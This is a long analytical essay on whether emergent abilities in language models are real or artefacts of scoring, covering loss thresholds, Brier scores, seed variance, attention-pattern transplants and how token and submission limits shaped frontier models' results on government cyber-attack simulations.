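*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, by Zhengxiao Du and colleagues at Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, comes closer to a metric-ablation suite because it tracks results on a dozen datasets across one series of models of increasing scale and re-scores two of the datasets with different metrics. The researchers trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens and tested them about every 43 billion tokens. They then trained 28 more models in smaller runs, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters and 33 to 500 billion tokens. All the models used the same mixture of English and Chinese training text, the same tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) and the same basic design.

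They plotted performance against pre-training loss instead of size or compute, and models of different sizes fell on the same curve. A small model trained for a long time did about as well on a dataset as a large one that had reached the same loss with less training.

| Type of task | English dataset | Chinese dataset | Pattern as the loss falls | Graded metrics tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | TriviaQA | NLPCC-KBQA | Improves from the start | No |
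| Choosing what happens next | HellaSwag | ClozeT | Improves from the start | No |
| Reading comprehension | RACE | C3 | Improves from the start | No |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to | WinoGrande | CLUEWSC | Improves from the start | No |
| Exam questions | MMLU | C-Eval | At chance until about 2.2 | Yes |
| Maths word problems | GSM8K | GSM8K in translation | At chance until about 2.2 | No |

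On the two exams, the turning point also appeared in the probability of the correct option and in the Brier score, so pass-or-fail scoring of single questions does not explain why the models did no better than guessing for so long.

But once the loss fell below 2.2, the scores climbed gradually, much as they did on the other eight datasets. Under the new metric, the curve still bends from a flat stretch into steady progress, but it shows no large rise between neighbouring checkpoints. A forecast made from the flat stretch would still miss the later progress. Whether the bend also looks like a jump depends on how far apart the measured models are. With a checkpoint every 43 billion tokens, the rise looks gradual, but a series of three or four finished models might have one on the flat stretch and the next far up the slope.

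Du and colleagues use the result to redefine emergence. They call an ability emergent if models with higher pre-training loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. In a series of models trained on the same amount of text, loss falls steadily with size, so a threshold in loss will appear as a threshold in size. Models trained on more text reach the same loss with fewer parameters, which may be why the sizes at which abilities appear match so poorly between model families. Meta's 13-billion-parameter LLaMA scored higher on MMLU than the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 with less compute, though better filtering of LLaMA's training text also contributed.

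### How general is the threshold at 2.2?

The four datasets that share a threshold represent only two kinds of task in two languages, because GSM8K and its translation contain the same problems and the two exams closely resemble each other. They therefore provide weaker evidence of a general change in the models than four unrelated datasets would.

The GSM8K word problems also lack a graded score. Their metric is exact match on the final answer after several steps of written reasoning, which can make smooth progress look like a long flat stretch. Only the exams have a bend known to survive a change of metric.

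Few training runs crossed the threshold. All 28 smaller runs stayed close to chance on the four datasets, so the only evidence of how performance climbs comes from the runs with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters.

The correlations that Du and colleagues report also cast doubt on whether the flat stretches ended at the same loss. Across the same checkpoints, the rank correlation between loss and score was −0.80 on MMLU and −0.83 on C-Eval, but −0.98 on GSM8K and −0.95 on its translation. If scores are pure noise for the share f of checkpoints with the highest loss, and follow the loss perfectly for the rest, the correlation has a size of 1 − f³. That gives a noisy stretch of about 58% of the checkpoints for MMLU and 29% for GSM8K. The calculation is crude, and noise in the later MMLU scores could account for some of the difference, but it suggests that scores on the word problems were already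 rising slowly at losses where MMLU was still at chance.

RACE is an awkward case for any explanation that covers all exams. Like MMLU, it consists of multiple-choice exam questions with solved examples in the prompt, yet scores on it improved from the start. The researchers suggest that RACE is easier, because each question comes with an article that contains the answer. That is plausible, but difficulty judged after seeing the curves cannot predict which tasks will have a threshold. (Format learning is another candidate, and testing it requires training models again.)

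The 2.2 threshold applies only to these models, because pre-training loss depends on the tokenizer and the training text. The researchers warn that losses from models trained on different text are not comparable. Using points read off published graphs, they also found the link between loss and performance in LLaMA, except early in the largest model's training. Those graphs covered only question answering and commonsense reasoning, so the threshold was not tested on exams or word problems in LLaMA.

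Later work supports the link between pre-training loss and capabilities. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) relies on a 2025 result by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models with the same pre-training loss have the same capabilities as long as the training data are fixed, even if the design and the tokenizer change. This may not hold in a suite that compares model families trained on different text, as most families that outsiders can test are.

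The choice of pass mark also affects whether tasks seem to emerge in the same order across models. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) compares the order in which tasks emerged during training for 36 pairs of models. With a fixed pass mark of 0.5 for every task, the average rank correlation between two models' orders was 0.86. When the pass mark was half of the model's best score on each task, the average was 0.53, and for one pair the correlation was only 0.09. A fixed mark mostly separates easy tasks from hard ones, and hard tasks tend to be hard for every model. A relative mark comes closer to locating when a model's score rises. With either mark, a consistent order implies that the tasks do not all emerge at once.

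### What a falling Brier score means

The dispute about the Brier score decides how much weight the 2023 results can bear, since Schaeffer and his co-authors made LaMDA's multiple-choice jumps disappear by switching to it. As mentioned earlier, a model that ignores the questions on a four-option test scores 0.75 if it spreads its probability equally and 1.5 if it bets everything on one letter. In general, if such a model always gives the four options the probabilities q₁ to q₄, and each letter is right equally often, its average score is

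0.5 + q₁² + q₂² + q₃² + q₄²

With probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the score is 1.02. A series of models could therefore improve smoothly from 1.5 through 1.02 to 0.75 by becoming less confident, without learning anything about the answers. Only a score below 0.75 requires some knowledge of them. On MMLU and C-Eval, the Brier score was already falling before the loss reached 2.2, but it was still above 0.75.

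Du and colleagues apply this to four of the LaMDA tasks from 2023, which have two, two, four and five options. Assuming the earlier study divided the score by the number of options, a model that gives every option equal probability would score 0.25, 0.25, 0.19 and 0.16. Only the largest LaMDA model did better than that. Du and colleagues conclude that the smooth curves support emergence after all, because the smaller models did no better than guessing.

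A model can have a bad Brier score and still know something about the task. If it always puts all its probability on one option, it scores 2 × (1 − a), where a is its accuracy. With 40% accuracy on a four-option test, it clearly knows something, yet it scores 1.2. It would need more than 62.5% accuracy to beat the 0.75 it would get by giving every option equal probability. The smaller LaMDA models may have been ignorant or overconfident, and their Brier scores do not distinguish the two.

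The average probability of the correct option is better evidence for the bend than the Brier curve. If the four probabilities add up to 1 and each letter is right equally often, a model that ignores the questions averages exactly 25%, however confident it is. This average also turned upwards near a loss of 2.2 on both exams.

Schaeffer and colleagues found by 2024 that the Brier score, which one of the group's leaders had proposed using in 2023, does little to help predict performance. Even when the probability a model gives the right option is known, the score depends on how the model divides the rest among the wrong options. If the right option gets 0.4, the score is 0.48 when the three wrong options get 0.2 each and 0.72 when one of them gets all of the remaining 0.6. Accuracy depends on the same division, which is part of why it is hard to predict.

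Changing the scoring can matter more than changing the wording. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) tries several scoring schemes from educational testing on ARC. Scores from a scheme based on the Brier score had an agreement of 0.86 with ordinary right-or-wrong scoring, compared with 0.93 after rephrasing the instructions and 0.96 after shuffling the options. But the Brier-based scheme also requires the model to write out a probability for every option instead of naming one answer. The 0.86 therefore reflects changes in both the metric and the task, which a clean ablation would separate.

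### Why only 39% of tasks followed a simple curve

Du used only twelve datasets, and Schaeffer's benchmarks are all multiple-choice. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) examined a larger set, the 46 tasks for which Gadre and colleagues had published results in 2024. These included HellaSwag, BoolQ's yes-or-no questions, and tasks from BIG-bench. For each task, they checked whether the score was a linear function of the model's transformed loss on held-out text, such as the exponential of the loss.

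Only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39%, came close. Lourie and colleagues sorted the other 28 into five groups:

- inverse, where larger models do worse
- nonmonotonic, where scores rise and fall
- noisy, where they improve but with a wide scatter
- trendless
- breakthrough, where an S-shaped curve fits better than a line

Only the breakthrough group resembles the jumps of 2022, so the 61% figure is not the share of tasks with jumps. Exact match also produces an S-shaped curve from a smoothly falling loss, and a noisy or trendless curve may come from a test with too few questions. The tasks were sorted by the shape of their plotted curves, with no numerical limit for a close fit, so another team might get a somewhat different percentage.

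The standard was also demanding, because a task on which the small models score at chance can't follow a straight line across the full range of models, even if the larger models improve regularly. The analysis used the scores as published, so it can't show how many of the 28 irregular curves would have become regular under a graded metric. Still, regular curves were the exception for ordinary scores on well-known tasks, which matters to anyone who treats smooth progress as normal and a jump as a deviation.

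### Small changes that altered the trend

Lourie and colleagues then compared these results with DataDecide, a collection of models that Magnusson and colleagues released in 2025 and that shares ten tasks with the 46. Lourie's group evaluated 200 DataDecide checkpoints, with 20 million to 1 billion parameters, on the same held-out text so that both sets of models had a common axis. They also switched the held-out text from C4, a collection of web pages, to code in 100 programming languages.

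| Task | What changed | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | Held-out text | Two training corpora look equally good on the web-page axis, but on the code axis C4 looks much better |
| CoQA (questions in a conversation) | Held-out text | The corpus that looks better on one axis looks worse on the other |
| CommonsenseQA | Experimental setup, including the number of answer options | A clean trend in DataDecide, ups and downs in the earlier study |
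| BoolQ | Range of models | No trend in DataDecide, whose models cover a narrow range of loss, but a visible one over the wider range |
| MMLU | Experimental setup | Scores rise in both, with a different shape and a different amount of noise |

The CommonsenseQA result is striking but hard to interpret, because the two studies differed in model design, prompt wording, number of solved examples and number of options, and any of these could be responsible. A suite that changes one factor at a time would show which. The HellaSwag and CoQA results bear directly on the threshold at 2.2, because they show that measuring scale by loss instead of size still requires an arbitrary choice of the text on which to measure the loss.

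Lourie and colleagues left SIQA, a test of social common sense, out of their analysis because a version of the test software used in the earlier study had a wrong answer key for it. With a faulty key, better models can get worse scores, and changing the metric would not reveal the cause.

### Replies and newer results

Krajewski and colleagues at Apple were partly responding to the claim that such forecasts are unreliable. They held constant much of what varied between the studies above by training all the models themselves, using one evaluation setup, and, for the main fits, keeping the ratio of training tokens to parameters at 20. Under these conditions their smooth formula worked on all twelve benchmarks, which suggests that part of the irregularity in the 46 tasks came from differences in conditions and not from the tasks.

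Their results do not contradict the threshold that Du and colleagues found. The twelve benchmarks included GSM8K but not MMLU. On GSM8K, the smooth formula predicted the larger runs better than the formula with a built-in bend, with an average error of 5.6 percentage points compared with 8.1. But those fits excluded the runs that scored closest to guessing, where a bend like the one Du and colleagues found would lie.

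In 2026, Lourie and colleagues repeated the 39% figure and added that well-chosen metrics can reduce the irregularity but not eliminate it. Their new experiments suggest that curves can also be irregular because small models are very sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings of a training run such as how large each update is. When they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, the pre-training loss of models between 4 and 34 million parameters followed no visible scaling law. A law appeared with 64 combinations and was accurate with 256. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

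These experiments measure loss, not task scores, but they imply a problem for scale ladders. If developers use mediocre settings at every scale, the small models will fall further short of their potential than the large ones, and the curve will look steeper than it should. Re-scoring can't correct this, because the small models really are worse.

Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, a follow-up from the same university group, stopped looking for one type of curve that fits all tasks. They trained a small neural network to predict the rest of a training run from the accuracies in its first fifth and the model's probabilities on 256,000 individual tokens. Its average error over 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for S-shaped curves fitted to the average loss, even though the curves were given the true future loss. A version of the network that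 received only average probabilities did worse overall. Two models with the same average can therefore differ in ways that affect task performance, at least when their training text differs. On MMLU, though, the detailed probabilities hardly helped, with an error of 2.02 points against 2.08 without them.

This makes irregular curves look more predictable than the 39% alone does, provided the forecaster has already seen part of the run. It is less clear whether the method would anticipate a sudden gain, because the average error over all later checkpoints can be small even if the network mispredicts the few where a score turns upwards.

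Graded metrics have done best at ranking alternatives, which is a more modest job than predicting when a jump will happen. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) reports that in DataDecide, metrics based on the probability of the answer made five benchmarks, including MMLU and HumanEval, more than 80% predictable with 0.01% of the target compute. DataDecide is meant to find out which training text will give the better large model. A developer can know that one corpus will beat another on MMLU without knowing at what scale either model will rise above guessing.

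A fair graded score is hard to define for written tasks such as GSM8K. *Hinted Scaling Laws* keeps right-or-wrong scoring and studies the range where accuracy stays flat by giving models increasing amounts of help with each problem. Accuracy rose smoothly with the amount of help, even for models that scored near zero without it, and more help had a similar effect to a larger model. Applying the same procedure to checkpoints on both sides of a loss threshold could show whether models that fail every word problem are still getting closer to solving them. However, the help changes the task, and a model that can finish a half-solved problem may be unable to start one.

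## Do jumps remain when training is repeated and the model is examined inside?

Most of the studies so far re-scored existing models, usually one at each size. If a larger model does much better than a smaller one under every metric, it really is better at the task, but the reason may be its size or luck in training. The random seed determines the model's starting parameter values and the order in which it goes through the training text. Researchers have to train the same design again from other seeds to find out how much luck mattered, and they have to look inside the network to find out what changed when the ability appeared.

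### Why one model at each size is not enough

Suppose that a model scores either 5% or 90% on a task, depending on whether it learned the right method during training, and that larger models are more likely to learn it.

| Model size | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of training runs that succeed | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
| Average score over many runs | 5% | 22% | 39% | 56% | 73% | 90% |
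| One run at each size | 5% | 5% | 5% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Another run at each size | 5% | 90% | 5% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

As a group, these models improve steadily with size. Each increase in size adds 20 percentage points to the chance of success and 17 points to the average score. But a developer who trains one model at each size will always see a jump of 85 points, because no model scores between 5% and 90%. There is a 61% chance that the curve will have a single jump, which could come at any of the five increases in size. Otherwise, the curve will fall at least once before it rises for good.

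Re-scoring can't correct this, because the successful models are better and will also score better under most graded metrics. Using the same seed number at every size doesn't help either because, as Zhao and colleagues point out, the starting values a seed produces at one size have no meaningful relation to those it produces at another. Averaging enough runs does help. In the middle of this example, the average of ten runs has a standard error of about 13 points, compared with about 3 for 200 runs.

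### Hundreds of runs on counting and addition

Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on two tasks, using 250 seeds at each model size for counting and 200 for addition. In the counting task, the model was given two numbers and had to write out every number from the first to the second. It was trained on sequences of up to 30 and tested on sequences of 60. In the addition task, it was trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested on numbers of 40. It wrote the answer backwards and received hints about digit positions, both of which make longer sums easier.

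The researchers enlarged the networks by adding either layers or attention heads. An attention head sets how much each token draws on each earlier token.

At many sizes, the runs fell into two clusters, one that failed on the longer problems and one that mostly solved them. The curves for two seeds could therefore look quite different, even with the same data and settings. On the counting task, seed 93 had the highest breakthroughness score and showed a clear jump, while seed 205 improved in nearly a straight line.

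On addition, the most common result jumped at a certain number of heads or layers, but the share of runs scoring above 20% and the average score of those runs both rose only gradually around that point. A gradual rise in the share of successful runs can produce such a jump. If the failing and successful runs form equally narrow clusters, the most common result switches from failure to success when the share of successes passes one half, however slowly that share is growing.

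Averaging did not remove one sudden change. The smallest networks all failed, and successful runs appeared abruptly once a network had three layers or two heads per layer. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as the minimum capacity needed to learn the task. On counting, single-layer networks of every width were almost perfect at the lengths they were trained on but failed at longer ones. Some size thresholds may therefore be real, but they were well below the sizes at which most runs succeeded, so someone with one run per size would probably put the threshold too high.

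Luck can also make larger models look worse. As Zhao and colleagues widened the counting networks, average accuracy fell and then rose. The average among runs that scored above 50% kept improving, so the dip came from a temporary fall in the share of successful runs.

To test whether exact match had created the clusters, the researchers re-scored the addition runs with the largest loss on any single token. The clusters remained at the sizes where they had been clear under exact match, and they also remained when the researchers used the lowest probability a model gave any token of the answer. On counting, the failed runs formed a broad bump under the loss metric instead of a tight group.

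Both tasks test models on longer problems than the ones they were trained on. Earlier studies that Zhao and colleagues cite found that training runs differ much more on unfamiliar problems than on problems like those in the training data, so results on ordinary benchmarks may cluster less.

A grammar experiment showed that the clusters can consist of models that learned different rules. The models learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fit both the correct English rule and a simpler one, which moves the first auxiliary verb in the sentence. On test sentences where the two rules gave different answers, models with three layers scored around 70%. Most models with six layers scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they had learned the wrong rule and applied it consistently.

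One result from the same experiment fits the gradual account less well. When the share of helpful sentences in the training data reached 10%, average accuracy over 80 seeds rose from near zero to about 80%. The share of successful runs must also have risen steeply, although testing more closely spaced mixtures might show a more gradual rise.

### Resetting part of a language model

Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost far too much, so Zhao and colleagues retrained part of the way from Qwen2.5-0.5B, an open model with half a billion parameters. They replaced the weights in its final attention layer and output layer with random values, then trained the whole model further on mixtures of news text and MMLU practice questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture, with new random values each time.

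With 5% MMLU questions in the mixture, most restarted models scored close to 0% on the test. With 10%, they split into a group near 0% and a group at or above the guessing level of 25%. With more than 20%, all scored around the guessing level or higher.

The split at 10% also appeared in the models' loss on MMLU. The researchers checked it with Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far results depart from the closest distribution with a single peak. A departure this large would occur less than once in a thousand times if there were only one peak. The training loss of the 80 models, however, formed one smooth peak. Nearly all the models trained on the 5% mixture scored zero on accuracy, but their MMLU loss still formed clusters. If pass-or-fail scoring had created the split, the clusters would have appeared in accuracy and not in loss.

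The larger Qwen2.5-1.5B consistently scored around or above the guessing level with the 10% mixture. Size may not be the only reason, because the researchers trained it for five passes through the data and the smaller model for only two. The number of restarts is also unclear, because the main text gives 80 for both models while an appendix gives 20 for each mixture with the larger one. If no run fails, the true failure rate could still be up to about 4% with 80 runs, or about 14% with 20.

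### Learning to answer with a letter

The models near 0% did not produce valid answers, so the two clusters probably differ mostly in whether the models had learned to reply with a letter. Only scores above 25% suggest that a model had also recovered some knowledge, and even the best restarted models did worse than the original Qwen model.

A graded metric doesn't remove this effect. Suppose a model gives each of the letters A to D a probability of 0.25%, and the other 99% to text that is not an answer. Its loss on the correct letter is about 6.0. If it learns only to answer with one of the four letters, each letter gets 25% and the loss drops to 1.39, even though the model hasn't learned anything about the subject. If researchers instead calculate the correct letter's share of the four letters' combined probability, they get 25% in both cases.

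Format learning may also partly explain the common loss threshold on exams. When researchers compare only the probabilities of the four letters, a model that can't yet connect letters with answers scores about 25%, just like a model that lacks the knowledge. Researchers could help distinguish the two by asking the same questions without options, as in the invented suite, or by training models on the format.

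Resetting layers is an imperfect substitute for training from scratch. All 80 models inherited their lower layers from the same original Qwen run, so the experiment can't measure the effect of luck in training those layers. It may also exaggerate the role of luck, because the models were damaged and had limited data to recover with. The researchers tried several mixtures, and the split was clearest with the one that left the smaller model only just able to relearn the format. The experiment shows that random starting values can decide whether a model acquires a skill it is barely able to learn, but not that another full training run of Qwen would have failed at MMLU.

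### Ten complete training runs at each size

Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence in *PolyPythias*. They trained models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, using nine new seeds for each size. With the original Pythia models, that makes ten complete runs per size. The new seeds changed both the starting parameters and how training documents were mixed into batches.

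Average benchmark accuracy was similar across seeds at each model size, except for two runs with 410 million parameters whose training loss had spiked. This seems to conflict with the two clusters that Zhao and colleagues found, but several of the benchmarks were too hard for any of these models, and a benchmark that every model fails can't separate them into clusters. Ten runs can also easily miss rare failures. If one run in ten fails on average, there is a 35% chance of seeing none in ten runs.

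Models trained from different seeds also gave different answers despite the stable averages. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between pairs of seeds using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On two sets of science questions, kappa settled at about 0.5. If each of four options were chosen equally often, two models with that kappa would give the same answer to about 63% of the questions.

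### Copying attention patterns between checkpoints

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) used these Pythia runs to study when individual skills appear and what changes inside the model. They tested four skills: repeating a string, completing a word that had appeared earlier, continuing a numbered list, and choosing which of two names correctly ends a sentence. They tested each skill with a single prompt and counted the skill as learned once the model gave the correct next token the highest probability.

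All ten runs with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million learned to repeat the string, but some smaller models never did. Runs of the same size learned it at very different points in training, although larger models learned it sooner on average. Unlike the Qwen experiment, these runs are evidence that chance affects ordinary pre-training.

The probability of the correct token stayed very low for a long time and then rose sharply between two neighbouring checkpoints. The researchers suspected that attention patterns, meaning the weights with which heads draw on earlier tokens, had changed in between. They tested this as follows:

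1. They ran the prompt through the first checkpoint that had the skill and recorded the pattern of every head.
2. They ran the same prompt through the preceding checkpoint, replacing one head's pattern with the later one and leaving the model's parameters unchanged.
3. They measured how much this raised the probability of the correct token, and repeated it for each head.
4. They selected the 16 heads with the largest effect and replaced all their patterns at once.

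The replacement gave the earlier checkpoint most of the later one's gain. In the repetition task, one attention head had learned to attend to the previous token and another to the token to be copied, and the model needed both. The rest of the earlier network could evidently already use these attention patterns, so the earlier checkpoint mainly lacked attention to the right tokens. Re-scoring the outputs with a different metric could not have shown this.

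The recovery may be somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose the heads using the same prompt on which they measured the gain. Sixteen heads is also a fairly large group. The paper's figures imply that the researchers chose from roughly 120 to 270 heads in each of the largest models, after excluding those that increasingly attended to the first token.

### How abrupt were these changes?

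Baherwani and colleagues found that different prompts for the same task succeeded at different times, which was one reason they analysed each prompt separately. A task's average over many prompts would therefore rise more gradually than their single-prompt curves. The important heads also overlapped only partly between prompts. For repetition in the 410-million-parameter models, on average, 23% of the heads selected for either of two prompts were selected for both, compared with about 5% expected by chance. In one run the overlap was barely above chance.

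The checkpoints are also far apart. After the first thousand steps, the Pythia runs have one checkpoint every 1,000 steps, and each step uses about 2 million tokens. A change that looks instantaneous could therefore have taken up to 2 billion tokens. Late in training, that is a small fraction of what the model has already received, but between steps 1,000 and 2,000 it doubles the total.

Probability can exaggerate a jump. Baherwani and colleagues present it as a continuous metric on which the jumps remain, but the probability of the correct token is the exponential of minus the loss. If the loss falls from 8.1 to 6.1, 4.1, 2.1 and 0.1, the probability rises from 0.03% to 0.2%, 1.7%, 12% and 90%. Most of the rise comes in the last step, even though every step reduces the loss by the same amount. A graph of the loss on the same prompts would be a better test of abruptness. This problem doesn't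 affect the copying experiment, which identifies what changed between two checkpoints, whether or not the change was sudden.

The researchers' artificial tasks do show abrupt falls in the loss. In one, a small transformer read 16 random bits and had to output 16 more, each determined by whether three particular input bits contained an odd or even number of 1s. The loss stayed level for long periods and then dropped sharply, each time as the network learned one output bit. When the researchers biased the attention heads towards the correct input bits from the start, the network learned almost immediately and the plateaus disappeared. With eight relevant bits per output instead of three, it made almost no progress in 10,000 steps without this help but finished learning in under 1,000 with it.

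In a second artificial task, each new cell depended on only three neighbouring cells of the previous row. Lengthening the rows made these cells harder to find but did not make the rule harder to apply. With longer rows, smooth learning gave way to a long plateau followed by a sudden drop. At 512 cells per row, the network did not learn the task unless it was given the correct attention pattern.

Abrupt changes are sometimes predictable. Aoyama and colleagues trained models with six combinations of batch size and text length, using three seeds for each, and induction heads formed at nearly the same point for every seed. Because these heads carry out a basic form of copying, the result is a useful counterexample to the random timing in the Pythia runs, but the experiments measured different things. Aoyama and colleagues followed the strongest induction head in each model, while Baherwani and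 colleagues waited for a correct answer to a particular prompt, which may depend on several heads.

A sudden improvement in a model's answers may also follow slow changes inside it. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) describes models that gradually learn internal features before suddenly mastering a task. Their performance on both training and test examples was poor until the sudden improvement, unlike in grokking, where a model first memorises its training examples and only much later does well on new ones.

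### Continuous probes on a small Shakespeare model

Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, also claim to have found an abrupt change that is not an effect of the metric. They trained a model with 3.6 million parameters to write Shakespeare one character at a time, repeating the training with five random seeds. At regular intervals they generated text and counted a word as correct if it appeared in the training text. Around step 250, the average length of correct words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters, and the variety of incorrect words peaked and then collapsed. Training and validation loss did not change suddenly.

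Hong and Hong also counted the correct and incorrect words in blocks of 21 words and calculated the index of dispersion (the variance divided by the mean) for each count. A value of 1 is typical of random, independent events. The index for correct words began near 1 and ended lower, while the index for incorrect words began low and ended near 1. They describe this exchange as the mark of a transition, supported by several independent continuous metrics.

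But most of the exchange follows from arithmetic. Every word in a block is either correct or incorrect, so the two counts always add to 21. If each word is correct with probability p, independently of the others, the index is 1 − p for correct words and p for incorrect ones. As p rises from near 0 to near 1, the two indices change places, even if p rises steadily.

The metrics are also not independent, because they all depend on the same labels. These labels are pass-or-fail, since one wrong letter usually makes a word incorrect. If the chance of getting each letter right rises from 60% to 90%, correct one-letter words become 1.5 times as common and correct three-letter words 3.4 times as common. The average length of correct words therefore rises even without an abrupt change in the model. The temporary peak in incorrect words is harder to explain this way, but Hong and Hong acknowledge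 that they did not examine the network's internal workings. Their evidence is much weaker than the evidence from repeated runs with a graded loss or from transferring attention patterns.

### Why the average loss can stay smooth

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed an explanation for how pre-training loss can fall smoothly even if models learn some skills abruptly. They assume that a model learns many separate skills, called quanta, that each is either learned or not, and that the most frequently used are learned first. If the k-th skill is needed with a frequency proportional to k^(−(α+1)), the loss that remains after learning n skills is proportional to n^(−α), apart from a constant. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n grows in proportion to model size, so loss follows a power law like the one Kaplan and colleagues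 measured.

If a skill affects one token in a thousand, and learning it cuts the loss on those tokens from 5 to 1, the average loss falls by only 0.004. Thousands of such drops at different times add up to a loss curve that looks smooth.

Michaud and colleagues demonstrated this with networks that learned 500 small tasks of varying frequency. The loss on each task stayed level and then fell abruptly, while the average over all tasks followed a power law. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat, 2026) reports a similar experiment with 64 tasks, in which the fall in the average loss was 22.6 times as wide as the fall on the median task. Networks generally learned frequent tasks earlier. In another experiment, a task that required two skills improved in two steps, with a plateau in between.

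Real language models follow this pattern less closely. Michaud and colleagues tracked the loss on individual tokens across Pythia models of different sizes. The loss on some tokens fell in one sharp drop, but the loss on most tokens fell at several sizes. They suggest that predicting most tokens requires several skills. That is possible, but the curves would look the same if the models learned each skill gradually.

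In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025), Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra developed a way to look for abrupt changes that the average loss hides. They track the loss on each example separately and group examples whose loss changes at similar times. Because one example may benefit from several breakthroughs, they also split each change in loss by the direction in which the model's parameters moved.

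A smooth average loss therefore can't show whether individual skills improved suddenly or gradually. It does limit how widespread a sudden gain can be, because the average would fall sharply if many common skills improved sharply at the same point in training. A narrow skill, however, may have little effect on the average. In the Qwen experiment, the training losses of 80 models formed one smooth peak, even though the models had split into two groups on MMLU.

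In a metric-ablation suite, a jump in a graded score on one series of models therefore needs two further checks. Researchers can repeat the training at sizes on both sides of the jump to see whether the chance of success rises suddenly or only the result of a particular run does. They can also transfer parts of a later checkpoint into an earlier one to see whether tasks that improve together depend on the same internal change. In their summary for the machine-learning conference ICML, Zhao and colleagues advise against judging what a given model size can do from a single model. For the largest models, though, researchers can usually afford only one training run.

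## How much do scoring choices shape the apparent jumps of recent frontier models?

Developers rarely release frontier models as a series that differs only in scale, so a "jump" in 2025 or 2026 usually means a large difference between one release and the next. Many of the results come from tests in which a model uses tools to work through a long task instead of writing a short answer. Evaluators have published some of these results under more than one scoring rule, and the choice of rule sometimes determines which release appears to have made the jump.

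### A simulated attack with 32 steps

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 and never finished. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview, which AISI received later, finished in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

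From Opus 4.6 to the first version of Mythos Preview, the completion rate rose from 0% to 30%, while the average share of completed steps rose from 50% to 69%. Only the pass-or-fail completion rate makes the ability look new.

If the steps were equally hard and independent, the completion rate would be the success rate per step raised to the power 32, as for exact match on a 32-token answer. Completion rates of 30% and 60% would then mean success rates per step of about 96.3% and 98.4%, so an improvement of about two percentage points per step would double the completion rate.

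The average number of completed steps gives a rough check of this assumption. If an attempt ends at the first failed step, a success rate of 96.3% per step gives an average of about 18 completed steps, but the observed average was 22. The three complete attempts contributed 96 steps, so the other seven averaged about 18, compared with the 12 expected if all steps were equally hard. The later steps may be harder than the early ones, though seven attempts are too few to be sure.

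At the other extreme, a model might always complete 31 steps and succeed at one difficult step 30% of the time. Its completion rate would also be 30%, but doubling it would require a large improvement on that one step. The steps also depend on each other. A model can often retry a failed step, so its success rate depends on how long AISI lets it continue.

Ten attempts leave a wide margin of error. The 95% confidence interval for the completion rate is about 7% to 65% for 3 successes and 26% to 88% for 6. Under the equal-step assumption, these correspond to 91.9–98.7% and 95.9–99.6% per step. If both versions were equally good and nine of the twenty attempts succeeded, their success counts would differ by three or more about 37% of the time by chance. Opus 4.6, with no successes in ten attempts, could have a true completion rate of up to about 26%. These figures account only for chance variation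 between attempts on one simulated network, so they don't show how the models would do on another.

AISI's second simulation, Cooling Tower, shows how a score of zero can mislead. The first version of Mythos Preview never completed this simulation, which focuses on industrial control systems, while the newer version did in 3 of 10 attempts. But the first version got stuck in the ordinary computer-network sections, so its failure didn't necessarily mean it was bad at the industrial part.

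### Limits on tokens and submissions

A token limit works like an item threshold, because a model that needs slightly more tokens than the limit fails the task. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt on its simulations, and Mythos Preview's average number of completed steps was still rising at that limit. AISI normally allows 2.5 million tokens on a separate set of shorter cyber tasks. Under that limit, GPT-5.5 succeeded on every attempt at five of the six tasks that would take an expert more than eight hours. Without the limit, it also solved the sixth on every attempt.

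*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, including The Last Ones, with ten to a thousand times the usual token limit. Scores on several benchmarks kept improving well beyond the usual limit, and newer models generally scored higher when they had more tokens. A test with a low token limit could therefore miss progress on hard tasks for several releases, then show a jump once a model could finish them within the limit.

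They also let models submit up to 999 answers per attempt. In one condition, the model learned after each submission whether its answer was correct, and the attempt ended at the first correct answer. Suppose each submission has an independent 5% chance of being right. A model allowed one submission would score 5%, while a model allowed 20 under this feedback rule would score 64%. If an evaluator changed the submission rule at the same time as the model, the difference would look like a jump between releases.

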